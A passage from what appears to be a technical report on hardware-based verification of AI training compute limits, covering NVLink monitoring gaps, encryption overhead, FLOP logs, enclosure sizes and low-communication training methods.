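Newer systems move even more data this way. Nvidia says sixth-generation NVLink, used in its Rubin accelerators, has a bandwidth of 3.6 terabytes per second, four times the H100's. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* also describes a link of 1.8 terabytes per second between the Vera CPU and the accelerators. Programs and data from the host can travel over that link without passing through a NIC, so a NIC interlock may also miss the instructions that would explain the traffic it records.

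A NIC interlock may be enough to enforce a limit on the number of racks, because racks normally have to use the scale-out network to train together. It cannot enforce a limit of 16 accelerators, since 72 can work together inside one rack without using that network.

A compute cap is harder to check. Petrie and Aarne's method of counting FLOP works only if every transfer carries the sender's log, and transfers over NVLink would carry no log if only the NICs had interlocks. Suppose eight accelerators each do 10 units of work and pass their results over NVLink to a ninth, which does another 10 and sends the outcome to a different rack. The ninth accelerator's NIC would report 10 units, although producing the outcome took 90.

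The verifier could avoid undercounting by attributing all the work done in the rack to every output, but that would be unfair to some honest developers. If nine unrelated jobs each used eight of the rack's 72 accelerators equally heavily, each certificate would show nine times the real amount. A developer could avoid this overcount by running only one job at a time on each rack, but would lose flexibility.

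The gap also covers training runs that stay within one rack and pass no gradients through a NIC. At the assumed speed of 10^15 operations per second for each accelerator, a rack could do about 5.6 × 10^23 operations in 90 days, roughly one-eighteenth of the European threshold of 10^25. A run of 10^25 operations therefore couldn't be hidden entirely in one rack and finished within three months. The missing NVLink record matters more for rules with lower thresholds and for models that several racks train in turn.

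In that last case, the weights have to move from one rack to another. They may travel over the frontend network, which carries saved weights and often has its own network adapters. A verifier who wants a complete record has to monitor those adapters as well as the ones on the backend network.

Monitoring NVLink directly would require help from the accelerator's manufacturer. Baker and colleagues point out that a device able to read all traffic between accelerators would require changes to hardware that is proprietary or packaged with the chips. Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing logs of different accelerators' memory contents to check that data leaving one matches data arriving at another. That would help only if the memory readings were accurate.

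The most practical remedy may be to put the whole rack in one enclosure. NVLink would then stay inside the enclosure, and the interlocks would cover every connection that crossed its boundary. The verifier could treat the rack as a black box and issue certificates for racks instead of single accelerators. The verifier would still need a trustworthy count of the operations inside, and technicians could no longer replace a failed accelerator without opening the enclosure.

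### What it costs to encrypt the traffic

Petrie and Aarne estimate how much of a chip's computing capacity encryption would use by counting the operations it needs. They assume about 50 operations to encrypt each byte with AES-256, a standard cipher, and half as many again to authenticate it, or 75 in total. An H100 can do 1.98 × 10^15 simple integer operations per second, so the share of its capacity needed is 75 times the bandwidth in bytes per second, divided by 1.98 × 10^15.

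| Path | H100 bandwidth | Operations needed per second | Share of chip's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 3,000 GB/s | 2.25 × 10^14 | About 11% |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 6.75 × 10^13 | About 3% |
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | 9.6 × 10^12 | About 0.5% |

The printed formula for PCIe mistakenly repeats the HBM bandwidth of 3,000 gigabytes per second, which would give 11 percent. The stated result of 0.5 percent matches a bandwidth of 128 gigabytes per second. For Rubin's faster NVLink, the same method gives 2.7 × 10^14 operations per second. That would still be about 3 percent of the chip's capacity only if Rubin were also four times as fast as the H100 at this arithmetic.

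These figures measure the amount of work, not the slowdown. Dedicated circuits could do the encryption without using the accelerator's processing blocks, and could prepare much of the cipher before the data arrived. But the estimate leaves out the time to read the buffer, check logs or hold data back. Ansari objected in April 2026 that a guarantee processor between the chip and the outside world would have to handle all the traffic, and that the published literature had not yet addressed how much this would reduce performance.

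Asad and Grunseid, who work at the confidential computing company Confidential.ai, have since supplied some relevant measurements. They ran the same workloads with confidential computing on and off, using one machine with eight Nvidia B200 accelerators. The accelerators encrypted their NVLink traffic when confidential computing was on.

| Test | Protection off | Protection on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
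| Delay for a short write to another accelerator | 3.7 microseconds | 14.5 microseconds | About four times as long |
| Training step, 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% longer |
| The same model, 8-bit numbers | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% longer |
| Training step, 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% longer |

NVLink lost 11 to 18 percent of its bandwidth in direct transfers between accelerators. For collective operations, in which several accelerators combine their results, Asad and Grunseid report a loss of about 10 percent, although their published rates work out to 13 to 16 percent. Matrix calculations were almost unaffected, so nearly all the extra training time came from communication.

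These results don't contradict the 3 percent estimate, which is a share of the chip's computing capacity, not a loss of bandwidth. But they show that a modest amount of encryption work can accompany a much larger slowdown. As a rough guess, Petrie and Aarne would consider a cost increase significant at 1 or 2 percent in typical conditions, 5 percent if regulation required the system, and 20 percent if it had high-level political support. A training step that takes 13 percent longer would exceed the first two thresholds but not the third.

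The measurements only partly answer Ansari. Nvidia's system encrypts the traffic but has no independent guarantee processor that samples it, adds up FLOP logs or blocks an unapproved transfer. Those tasks might make a real interlock slower, though better encryption hardware might make it faster. Asad and Grunseid also did not measure traffic between machines, which a NIC interlock would handle.

### Confidential computing across several accelerators

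Ansari described confidential computing as limited to single-GPU work, which was a fair description of the H100. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 protects its PCIe traffic but not its HBM or NVLink traffic, so H100s must go through the host to communicate securely with each other. The same study reports that Blackwell added encryption for both. Asad and Grunseid's tests confirm that Blackwell can protect a job across eight accelerators in one machine.

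In *Confidential AI Solutions*, Nvidia now advertises a single protected environment for a whole rack, covering the 72 accelerators, 36 CPUs and their connections in a Vera Rubin NVL72. Nvidia lists that system as in full production and claims up to 98 percent of unprotected performance. Asad and Grunseid found similar results for answering users' requests on Blackwell, with losses of 1 to 3 percent when they configured the software well, but one unmodified setup lost 34 to 39 percent. Training was slower than Nvidia's figure suggests, as the table shows. The rack-scale claims come from the manufacturer, and protecting a training run across many racks goes beyond them.

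For a verifier, the most useful part of confidential computing is attestation, a signed proof of which software the machine loaded at the start. Petrie and Aarne describe two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that use this kind of technology to record how a model was trained. In EQTY Lab's approach, the CPU and GPU keys sign a record of the initial software, and a session key signs the code and data loaded afterwards. An auditor with the full logs can then check that the declared software ran.

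The developer can still run other jobs without this software, so its records don't show that nothing else ran. Baker and colleagues hope that permanent secure boot could prevent this by making the record-keeping software compulsory.

Confidential computing was designed to protect a customer from the machine's operator, but in verification the prover is often both customer and operator. Asad and Grunseid measured its speed but did not test whether the protection held. The encryption would also prevent a separate monitor on NVLink from reading the traffic unless the verifier had the key.

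### Turning readings into claims about work

Even with complete, accurate readings, the verifier has to work out whether they came from training, answering users or something else.

The simplest method relies on human auditors to judge whether the accelerator's work was permitted. At random moments, the guarantee processor stores a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the data does) of the accelerator's memory. The developer later hands over the full snapshots, together with the code and data that explain how the memory changed from one to the next. Auditors can check the hashes and the explanation, but this takes a lot of skilled time and exposes the developer's secrets to them. An automatic classifier would protect the secrets better, but it could mistake permitted work for forbidden work, or the reverse.

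Kernel logs could support either method, but they may be far larger than Petrie and Aarne expected. They estimated 10 kilobytes per second for each accelerator, assuming 10 kernels per second at one kilobyte each. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, a small artificial workload that imitated a language model producing text launched about 181 kernels in each 2.6-millisecond step. At that rate of almost 70,000 kernels per second, the log would grow by about 70 megabytes per second if each kernel took one kilobyte. This is not a general estimate, because training usually has longer-running kernels and a log could compress repeated steps. But Petrie and Aarne's estimate could be thousands of times too low for some work.

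Compression requires care, because developers already combine kernels for speed. A feature called CUDA graphs lets software record a sequence of kernels once and then launch it with a single command. A monitor that counted only commands would count one when 181 kernels ran. The monitor therefore needs the recorded sequence and the number of times the accelerator repeated it.

Compute-graph declaration relies more on the developer to explain the computation. A compute graph lists operations and shows which data each one uses and produces. One entry might record that an accelerator multiplied blocks A and B and stored the result in C, and the next that it sent C to another accelerator. A verifier can trace these entries backwards from a set of weights to find all the declared work that contributed to them.

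With a static declaration, the developer supplies the whole graph, and the guarantee processor can check it against the rule before the job begins. This doesn't suit a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text to different parts of the network depending on its content. For such models, Petrie and Aarne prefer a dynamic declaration, in which the system reports each operation as it happens. Once the graph is reliable, counting the linked accelerators or the FLOP behind a result should be fairly simple. Recognising reinforcement learning, or showing that the developer ran a safety test properly, would require further research.

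The guarantee processor can test a declaration by repeating part of the work. If the accelerator multiplies two 8,192-by-8,192 matrices, the result has about 67 million entries. Recomputing 1,000 of them takes about 16 million operations, compared with 1.1 trillion for the full multiplication. If 1 percent of the entries were wrong, a random sample of 1,000 would almost certainly include at least one error. The guarantee processor that Petrie and Aarne suggest could do far more work than this check requires, since it could keep up with one of a Blackwell chip's 192 main processing blocks.

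Reading the data may limit the guarantee processor more than doing the arithmetic. To recompute those 1,000 entries separately, it would have to read about 33 megabytes of inputs, at two bytes per number. An accelerator running at 10^15 operations per second would finish the multiplication in about a millisecond, so checking every such multiplication this way would require reading about 30 gigabytes per second. Choosing entries from the same rows and columns would reduce the reading but make the sample less independent. The inputs must also stay unchanged until the check is finished, which could force the accelerator to wait.

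A successful check shows that the result matches the declared operation, but the accelerator could still have done other work. To rule that out, the verifier needs compute accounting, including a way to confirm when the accelerator was idle.

Nobody appears to have demonstrated this whole process on a frontier training system. Baker and colleagues list it as an open problem to verify from the traffic between accelerators that a cluster ran only the declared work. Petrie and Aarne ask how hard it would be for a prover to fake a whole compute graph if it could falsify memory reads but not network traffic. They also ask whether a monitor in the HBM or on the accelerator chip would be much safer than one in the NIC. They suggest building an early prototype on an existing programmable NIC and leaving the security requirements until later. Such a prototype could show whether honest readings are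 enough to identify the work, but a separate attempt to break the system would be needed to test whether a prover could falsify those readings.

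## Auxiliary devices and computation outside the enclosure

Besides accelerators, an AI rack contains CPUs, network cards and switches that handle the same data, and some of them can do arithmetic on it. A certificate depends on all relevant paths passing through the monitor, so the verifier has to account for these auxiliary devices. Devices that compute could add uncounted operations, and devices that only carry or store data could connect machines or bring in earlier results without leaving a record.

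### How much arithmetic the other chips can do

The host CPU is the most flexible auxiliary device because it can run a training program itself, as well as launch kernels. An NVL72 rack has one CPU for every two accelerators, so each CPU would have to work at a fifth of an accelerator's speed to add 10 percent to the rack's arithmetic. CPUs are usually much slower than that. If each CPU does 10^13 operations per second and each accelerator 10^15 (both assumed round figures), the rack's 36 CPUs add 0.5 percent. At these speeds, the CPUs of 180 racks would do about 5 × 10^23 operations in 90 days, a twentieth of the European threshold.

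A network card (NIC) that passes 100 gigabytes per second would have to do 100 operations on every byte to reach 1 percent of one accelerator's speed. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption alone takes about 75 operations per byte, but the circuits that do it cannot multiply matrices. A data processing unit (DPU) is a NIC with its own processor cores and memory. Its cores can also work on data already in memory, so its network traffic does not limit how much it can compute, and the verifier would have to look up the speed of the particular model.

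Some switches add numbers as they pass through. Nvidia calls its version SHARP, for Scalable Hierarchical Aggregation and Reduction Protocol. A switch can't add values faster than they arrive, so its bandwidth limits how many additions it can do. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, puts the NVLink bandwidth of an NVL72 at 1.8 terabytes per second for each accelerator and 130 terabytes per second in total. One addition for every two-byte value would be 6.5 × 10^13 operations per second, or 0.09 percent of what the 72 accelerators do.

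Manufacturers are still developing HBM with built-in processors, which could do some calculations without sending the data to the accelerator. If these processors did one multiplication and one addition for each two-byte value at the H100's memory bandwidth of 3 terabytes per second, their work would amount to 0.3 percent of the accelerator's arithmetic. Data might move faster inside the memory than out of it, and if it moved ten times as fast, the share would be 3 percent. Even the smallest enclosure would contain these processors, but a counter on the main chip might not include their work.

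| Device | Rough share of the rack's arithmetic | Rule it could affect most |
|---|---|---|
| Host CPUs | 0.5%, at the assumed speed | Approved models only; no undeclared training |
| NICs and DPUs | 0.1%, at ten operations per byte | Cluster-size limit |
| NVLink switches | 0.09% | Compute cap, because they mix results from many accelerators |
| Processors in HBM | 0.3%, if installed | Approved models only |
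| Drives | None | Compute cap; approved models only |
| Management controller and network | Almost none | Any rule that relies on its readings |
| Bridge between clusters | None | Cluster-size limit |

The shares add up to about 1 percent. A verifier could add 1 or 2 percent to every certified total to cover this, so the hypothetical certificate for 80 units would count as 81 or 82 against a cap of 100. This is much cheaper than putting a monitor on every chip, but it works only if inspectors have confirmed which devices the rack contains, because the estimate does not cover additional processors.

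Operation counts can understate the importance of processors built into HBM. When a model writes an answer for a single user, it uses each weight only about once per token, so memory speed usually limits the work more than arithmetic does. These processors could therefore do much of this work while adding very little to the FLOP total. That hardly affects a cap on training compute, but it would affect a rule about which models may run.

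### Devices that carry or store data

Petrie and Aarne's method of counting FLOP begins by switching each accelerator off for long enough to clear its memory, then starts the counter at zero. A drive keeps its contents without power, so the weights from an earlier run can survive this reset. A trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter takes up 2 terabytes, and an NVL72 has 144 drive slots. The drives do no training, but the monitor has to record what the accelerators load from them, or the new count will leave out the computing that produced those weights.

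The management network carries far less data, but it gives wide access to the machine. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the baseboard management controller as a small separate computer with its own memory and network connection. Technicians who log in to it can operate the main CPU as if sitting at its keyboard, update firmware, and switch the power on or off. A verifier has to consider that anyone with this access might change the software that produces the readings. In confidential mode, Nvidia's accelerators block the controller from customers' data and give it only general information about the card's health. This closes a possible path for data, but it also removes most of the evidence available to a guarantee processor in the management module.

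Even a slow link can carry a finished model. At an assumed speed of 1 gigabit per second, copying 2 terabytes takes about four and a half hours. Two clusters could not exchange that much data at every training step, because the steps measured on Blackwell machines lasted 2 to 18 seconds. A verifier checking cluster size can therefore tolerate a link this slow, but a verifier checking a compute cap needs a record of what crossed it.

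Petrie and Aarne also list bridge devices, which join two clusters that the prover has declared separate, among the threats to the system. A bridge doesn't have to compute anything itself, because the violation is that two permitted clusters work as one larger cluster. If the guarantee processors encrypt all traffic and give keys only to declared receivers, the accelerators on the far side of a bridge can't read what it delivers. This protects only the links whose encryption the guarantee processors control. If only the backend NICs have interlocks, the verifier can't rule out a bridge over the frontend network or NVLink.

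For most auxiliary devices, the missing operations cause a small, fairly predictable error, which a margin can cover. Hidden connections are more serious because the error they cause does not depend on the device's own speed. For example, a drive that does no arithmetic could bring in the result of 40 units of earlier training.

### SHARP and the problem of encrypted sums

In-network aggregation involves trivial arithmetic, but the connection between the accelerators and the switch matters. Suppose two accelerators have computed gradients of 3 and 5 for the same weight. Without SHARP, they exchange numbers and do the addition themselves. With SHARP, each sends its number to the switch, which adds them and sends 8 back to both.

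SHARP reduces traffic because each accelerator sends its gradients only once. In a common method without SHARP, the accelerators pass partial sums around a ring, and each of N accelerators sends 2(N − 1)/N times the size of its gradients, which is 1.75 times for eight accelerators and almost twice for 72.

A switch cannot usefully add gradients that an interlock has encrypted. AES-GCM, the method that Petrie and Aarne propose, combines each message with its own stream of seemingly random bits. If a switch added two encrypted gradients, the receiver could not recover the sum, and the authentication code would show that someone had altered the message.

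Petrie and Aarne propose making the switch a FlexHEG node. It would decrypt the gradients, add them, encrypt the result and send it on. Its guarantee processor would also need to merge the FLOP logs that came with the gradients, so that the sum's log included the history of every accelerator that contributed. At 75 operations per byte, the cryptography would take about 150 operations for each two-byte value, while the addition would take one. The switch would need dedicated circuits for the cryptography, and its own enclosure unless it shared one with the accelerators.

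Because each sender uses one key for all its receivers, a switch that adds gradients from 72 accelerators would also hold 72 keys, and anyone who broke into it could read or forge traffic from all 72 accelerators. The senders could make forgery harder by occasionally signing a record of what they had sent, using a private key that the switch does not have, but the attacker could still read the traffic.

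Nvidia has faced a similar choice in confidential computing. On Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, one protected environment can include eight accelerators and the four switches between them, and Nertney and Mandakolathur report that traffic over NVLink stays unencrypted. According to Nvidia's announcement of this mode, attestation now measures the configuration of the switches as well as the accelerators. The switches are therefore checked, but nobody has given them a guarantee processor or a log of operations.

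Even so, Nvidia's (2025) release notes for the software list the multicast functions as unsupported in this mode. Multicast lets a switch send the same data to several accelerators at once, and Nvidia treats it and NVLink SHARP as one feature in its notes for a newer rack, the GB300 NVL72. Customers who use the protected mode on Hopper therefore probably lose aggregation in the switch. Encryption can't be the reason, since the links in that mode carry unencrypted data.

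Blackwell does encrypt NVLink, but the news site gentic.news relays a user's report that multicast is missing there too, and that this made one large model run 61 percent slower. Nobody appears to have confirmed the report. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports throughput losses of only 1 to 7.5 percent for the same model. The two results may be compatible, because Nvidia ran its unprotected baseline without a memory option that can speed up communication between accelerators, so the baseline may already have lacked the multicast that protection would remove.

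The confidential-computing company Tinfoil (2026) measured training throughput losses of 18 to 32 percent on Blackwell, which would make a training step 22 to 47 percent longer. Asad and Grunseid measured lower losses, of 11 to 24 percent. Tinfoil's figures include the effects of everything that protection changes, so giving up aggregation can account for only part of them. Petrie and Aarne would consider a slowdown of 5 percent significant if regulation required the system, and 20 percent if the system had high-level political support. All the measured slowdowns exceed 5 percent, and the larger ones also exceed 20 percent.

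SHARP is easy to turn off with a setting in Nvidia's communication library, and the accelerators then do the additions themselves. This also simplifies the verifier's work, because every gradient stays encrypted between one guarantee processor and the next. For a first version of FlexHEG, accepting slower communication is probably better than adding a new kind of trusted switch. Once the whole rack is inside one enclosure, this choice is largely unnecessary for NVLink, because the links no longer need encryption and the switch has the same physical protection as the accelerators.

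### Chip, tray, rack or data centre

A larger enclosure holds more of the auxiliary devices, leaving fewer connections to monitor, but it also contains more parts that can fail. Petrie and Aarne would prefer never to open an enclosure once it is closed, so the rate of repairs limits how large it can sensibly be.

The best evidence cited on repairs comes from Meta's training run for Llama 3, which had 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,000 H100s. Meta attributed 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems. Applying that share to all 466 gives at most 363 hardware interruptions, or about 0.15 per accelerator per year. The table applies this rate to enclosures of different sizes.

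| Enclosure | Auxiliary devices it adds | Accelerators behind one seal | Hardware interruptions | Enclosures in 18 racks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | HBM and any processors in it | 1 | One every 6.5 years | 1,296 |
| Tray | CPUs, NICs, drives, management controller | 4 | One every 20 months | 324 |
| Rack | NVLink switches | 72 | One every 33 days | 18 |
| Data centre of 16,000 accelerators | Scale-out switches, storage, frontend network | 16,000 | Six or seven a day | Part of one |

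The number of interruptions differs from the number of repairs, because a restart clears many faults and some broken parts don't stop a run. The figures also come from H100 servers in 2024, and liquid-cooled racks may fail at a different rate. As a rough guide, if technicians had to open a rack after every such interruption, 180 racks would need about five openings a day, and each opening would be a legitimate reason for a broken seal. Petrie and Aarne therefore want rules for maintenance access, so that nobody can pass off tampering as a repair.

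Spare accelerators inside the enclosure would reduce how often it has to be opened. Suppose one hardware interruption in five permanently disables an accelerator. A rack would then lose about 2.2 accelerators a year. If the failures are independent, a rack with four spares has about a 93 percent chance of lasting a year without a replacement, and one with six spares has about a 99 percent chance. Six spares would increase the number of accelerators in the rack by about 8 percent. Petrie and Aarne compare this to solid-state drives, which contain extra memory for the same reason.

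Whether spares help depends on the network. In an NVL72, every accelerator connects to central switches, so the others can keep working when one fails. Google arranges its TPUs in a grid where chips pass data through their neighbours, so a single failure complicates routing. According to Nvidia's driver notes, the NVLink network can keep running at reduced bandwidth when one switch tray has failed or been removed. If nine trays share the load evenly, the loss would be about a ninth. A sealed rack could therefore keep running after one such failure without immediate repair, but it would be less able to tolerate another.

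Cooling is easier with a rack-sized enclosure than with a chip-sized one. An enclosure between a chip and its cooling plate has to be very thin and conduct heat well. A rack-sized enclosure could contain its own liquid loop and pass the heat to an outside loop through a heat exchanger at the boundary. Racks also come in standard dimensions, so engineers could design one enclosure for several generations of machine.

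Smaller enclosures are better for security. To free enough accelerators to reach the European threshold in three months, an attacker would have to defeat 1,296 chip enclosures, but only 18 rack enclosures. Tampering with a chip's own circuits would also probably require advanced equipment, such as a machine that cuts with a focused beam of ions. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining the two sizes, with a larger casing that makes it hard to bring such tools near the chip.

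Treating the whole data centre as a single enclosure avoids most of the maintenance problem, because technicians can replace parts inside it without breaking a seal. But the verifier then has to watch the people and equipment that cross the boundary every day. Baker and colleagues mention shielding against electromagnetic waves, which might require a large metal cage, and guards who check that operators don't leave with unauthorised storage devices. The prover would trust these guards, since their job is to protect its secrets. A verifier would want similar checks on drives and processors coming in.

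The rack seems the best compromise for rules about training, because it encloses the NVLink network and nearly all the auxiliary devices while keeping the number of seals manageable. But this depends on racks rarely needing repair. If they had to be opened every month, trays with a monitored switch between them might be more secure in practice, even though the verifier would again have to deal with encrypted NVLink traffic.

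### The cost of closing the remaining gaps

Some devices will stay outside the enclosure whatever its size, and others will be inside it but out of the monitor's view. The verifier can monitor these devices, have the prover remove them, limit their bandwidth or inspect them.

Monitoring keeps the machine's functions intact but increases the amount of hardware that the verifier must trust. Attestation already covers the software on suitable CPUs and, on Hopper, the configuration of the switches. But Nvidia's protection doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks, and the prover usually has physical access. In Hopper's mode for eight accelerators, the software also can't replace its encryption keys during a job, so users have to shut down the protected environment and start it again. The monitor has to cover each restart.

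Removal works well for devices that the job doesn't need. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes data centres that house only AI computing, because power readings for a whole building reveal little if other power-hungry work goes on inside. It rates this proposal as highly feasible within one to two years. Ansari likewise notes that power data alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. The operator would have to house its other computing elsewhere, which may be expensive for a cloud company that sells both. Host CPUs have to stay because the accelerators can't start work without them, but inspectors could have unused drive slots blocked.

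A modest bandwidth limit would make a bridge of little use for training across many machines, which depends on fast links. In Petrie and Aarne's protocol, an outside authority could approve each connection between devices and limit its speed or duration. Such a limit would also restrict legitimate designs. SemiAnalysis reports that NVLink carries 1.8 terabytes per second, 36 times the 50 gigabytes per second that each accelerator has over InfiniBand, and that mixture-of-experts models such as Kimi K2.5 do not tolerate the slower connection at scale. A cap on the links between racks would therefore push developers towards models that fit within one rack.

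The same limit does little to stop the transfer of finished weights. At 50 gigabytes per second, a 2-terabyte model crosses a link in 40 seconds. Stretching the transfer to 90 days would require a limit of about 260 kilobytes per second, which is too slow for loading saved weights after an ordinary interruption. To enforce a compute cap, the verifier is better off letting the data through and recording it.

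Inspection suits hardware that rarely changes, such as the cards in a tray and the cables between clusters. An inspector can compare the hardware with the declared list, but sees only what is there that day. Inspection also requires access that the prover may not want to give. The same 2025 report recommends keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, where visits could expose other secrets. Inspecting a sealed rack means breaking the seal. Inspectors could avoid extra openings by visiting when the rack is already open for repairs, but the prover schedules the repairs and would know when to expect them.

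## Work spread over many accelerators and sites

In a training run across 18 NVL72 racks, each of the 1,296 accelerators does less than a thousandth of the work, and its record shows only ordinary matrix multiplication. Even with truthful records from every chip, a verifier would therefore learn little without knowing which records belong to the same model. The fourth premise behind a certificate is that the verifier has joined these records correctly.

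Cloud companies can already do some of this joining because they can see which machines a customer has connected. Petrie and Aarne think such monitoring could expose a developer who describes one large, tightly networked run as a mixture of smaller jobs. It would miss a series of runs that the developer calls unrelated even though each starts from the weights of the last. Software that classifies workloads has a similar weakness. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, but only where the operator cooperated. Their accuracy falls when a developer spreads the training across several providers.

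### How devices form an encrypted cluster

FlexHEG joins the records while the work is going on. The guarantee processors first have to establish which devices they are exchanging data with, and Petrie and Aarne set out a protocol for this:

1. The prover declares the network as a list of device identities, stating which device may send data to which.
2. Each guarantee processor reads this declaration and lists the devices to which it will send.
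3. It obtains the public keys of those devices, either from an outside governance system or from a table stored locally.
4. It generates a random session key for its outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key with each approved receiver's public key and sends it to that receiver.
6. The receivers decrypt the session key and can check that the sender has approval.
7. They load the key into their encryption hardware, which decrypts the sender's data from then on.

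Public-key encryption is slow, so the devices use it only for the short session keys and encrypt the data with a faster cipher. Each sender uses one session key for all its receivers because accelerators often send the same data to many others.

The choice in step 3 determines how much the verifier learns. If the devices must request keys from an outside system, that system receives a description of every cluster before the job starts, and it can refuse a cluster that is too large or limit its connections. If the devices use a local table instead, they still exclude outside devices, but nobody outside learns how the cluster is set up.

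Either way, the list of keys has to be correct. If it included the key of a machine with no guarantee processor, the rest of the cluster would treat that machine as monitored. The manufacturer would normally supply the list. For an agreement between states, Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party monitoring the production of the devices publish its own list, so that others can compare the lists.

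### The FLOP log

Once the cluster exists, the interlocks can record how much computing lies behind each piece of data. After the power-off clears each accelerator's memory, its interlock creates a new session identity with a count of zero. Whenever the accelerator sends data, the interlock puts its whole log in front of the data, with a separate count for each device that could have contributed. The receiving interlock adds any devices missing from its own log and keeps the higher count for those already listed.

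An example from Petrie and Aarne shows why the counts must stay separate. Accelerator A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to accelerator B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each device kept only a single total, B would report 3,000, and A would add this to its own 2,000 to get 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000. With separate entries, B's log reads "A: 2,000; B: 1,000". When the log reaches A, which already has the first entry, A adds only the second and gets 3,000.

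The log needs about 28 bytes per device, 16 for the session identity and 12 for the count. It would take up about 36 kilobytes for the 1,296 accelerators in 18 racks, and about 30 megabytes for a million sources. Petrie and Aarne consider 30 megabytes insignificant beside the gigabytes that accelerators usually exchange. The size could still matter in very large clusters that send many short messages, since a 30-megabyte log would triple the length of a 15-megabyte message. Petrie and Aarne would let intermediate devices summarise groups of counts where the network layout allows it.

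An accelerator may start sending a result before it has finished computing it. Because the log is sent first, it would then omit the last operations. To account for them, the interlock can add an allowance to the count in advance and halt the transmission if the accelerator exceeds that allowance. It also holds back incoming data until the transmission ends, so that new data cannot affect the result being sent. Receivers keep the highest count for each device instead of adding successive counts together, so the error from the allowance stays fixed as data circulates.

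The total can be too high because it includes all the work that could have influenced the data, whether or not it did. It can also miss work, since if a device runs failed attempts for a week and then sends nothing, no other device's log includes that week.

### Data from outside the cluster

A third machine in the example, C, has no interlock. It does 4,000 operations and sends its result to A. Because no log precedes the result, it counts as plain data, like a downloaded book. A's total therefore stays at 3,000 operations, although the work behind its data now amounts to 7,000.

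In Petrie and Aarne's design, the guarantee processor can at least record that data came in by logging its size and a hash. The verifier then knows that the computing total is incomplete until somebody explains that entry. An auditor might inspect the data, perhaps by sampling it and tracing the sources, and sign the same hash to confirm that people produced it. This works best for books and web pages. If another model wrote the text, as is now common for training data, the auditor would also have to find out how much computing that took.

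Delaying outside data requires less judgement. The system could be set to accept outside data only if someone had registered its hash a certain time before, with an auditor or on a public blockchain. The data would then be too old to be a recent result from another cluster. Petrie and Aarne think a delay of a few seconds might keep clusters from training in parallel, and the interlock could impose that delay by holding the data in a buffer. The months-long delay meant to guard against a series of runs would require the registered hashes.

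In the paper's example, a system halts any workload at 10^26 operations and holds outside data for three months. If the weights stay on monitored devices, the log stays with them, so the next run's count cannot start from zero. If the weights leave and come back as outside data, they must wait the three months. By the paper's estimate, reaching 10^27 operations would take ten restarts and so at least 30 months. Ten runs have only nine waits between them, or 27 months, so the 30-month figure assumes that the runs themselves take three months in total.

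The delay has a proportionally greater effect on developers with more hardware. A developer with about 1,800 racks could do 10^27 operations in three months without the rule, and the delay would extend this to 30 months. A developer with 180 racks would need 30 months even without the rule, and the delay would extend this to 57 months.

### The burden on ordinary users

Petrie and Aarne want the system to raise few false alarms, make compliance quick to demonstrate, and leave development and debugging largely undisturbed. The FLOP log probably meets these aims, since it runs automatically. The treatment of outside data is harder on users, and much harder on some than on others.

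The three-month wait for outside data would hardly affect someone who trains a model from scratch on a fixed public dataset. One person could register the dataset's hash, and everybody could use the data three months later. Cleaning or reordering the data changes the hash, however, so the wait would start again unless the user prepared the data on monitored machines. Adapting an existing open model is harder, because its weights are outside data too. Few if any models now come with a FLOP log, so the user would have to wait or persuade the verifier to accept an estimate of the original training compute.

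Companies that answer users' questions cannot delay them by months, and no auditor could read them all, so the devices would have to let the questions in unexplained, up to a cumulative limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) estimate in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* that a group of 72 accelerators serving a large model exchanges about 1.4 megabytes of text per second with the outside. If half of this is incoming, the group takes in about 2 terabytes a month, as much as the weights of a trillion-parameter model. A limit high enough for this traffic would therefore also allow in a finished model, and the verifier would have to set a much lower limit for racks that do training.

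The counter is also inconvenient on shared machines. If an accelerator had been used to answer questions for a month, that month's operations would be added to the count for the next model it helped train, unless the operator restarted the accelerator first. A cloud company would have to restart machines between customers, which is tolerable for long jobs but wasteful for short ones.

### Training with little communication

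The idea that a few seconds' delay would stop clusters from training a model together is based on the usual training method. Each group of accelerators holds a copy of the model, calculates gradients on its own share of the data, and averages them with the other groups at every step. This method is impractical over slow links. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that with a model of 671 billion parameters and home connections that upload 60 megabits per second, each exchange of gradients would take about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years.

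In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues published a method called DiLoCo, for distributed low-communication training, which makes the exchanges much rarer. According to *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026), it goes back to federated learning, in which many consumer devices train a model together without handing over their data. Each of M groups starts from the same weights, θ_old, and trains alone for H steps until it has its own version, θ_m. The groups then calculate the average change:

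Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m)

An "outer" optimiser updates the shared weights using Δ as if it were a gradient, and every group continues from the updated weights. With H at 500, the groups communicate 500 times less often than in ordinary training, and Epoch AI reports only a small loss of quality.

Later work reduced the traffic further. Developers send the changes as 8-bit or 4-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, or send only the most important changes. Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into fragments and exchanges one at a time while training continues. The company Pluralis splits the model between machines and compresses the intermediate results that pass between them. When a model is split this way, doubling its width doubles the communication but quadruples the computing, so larger models need less communication per operation.

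| Run | Parameters | Where it ran | Communication | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Contributors' machines, over the internet | 8-bit updates every 100 steps; 38 minutes' work, then a 7-minute exchange | About as capable as a centrally trained model with similar compute |
| Pluralis, Protocol Model | 8 billion | Separate machines, over the internet | Intermediate results up to 100 times smaller | Successful training |
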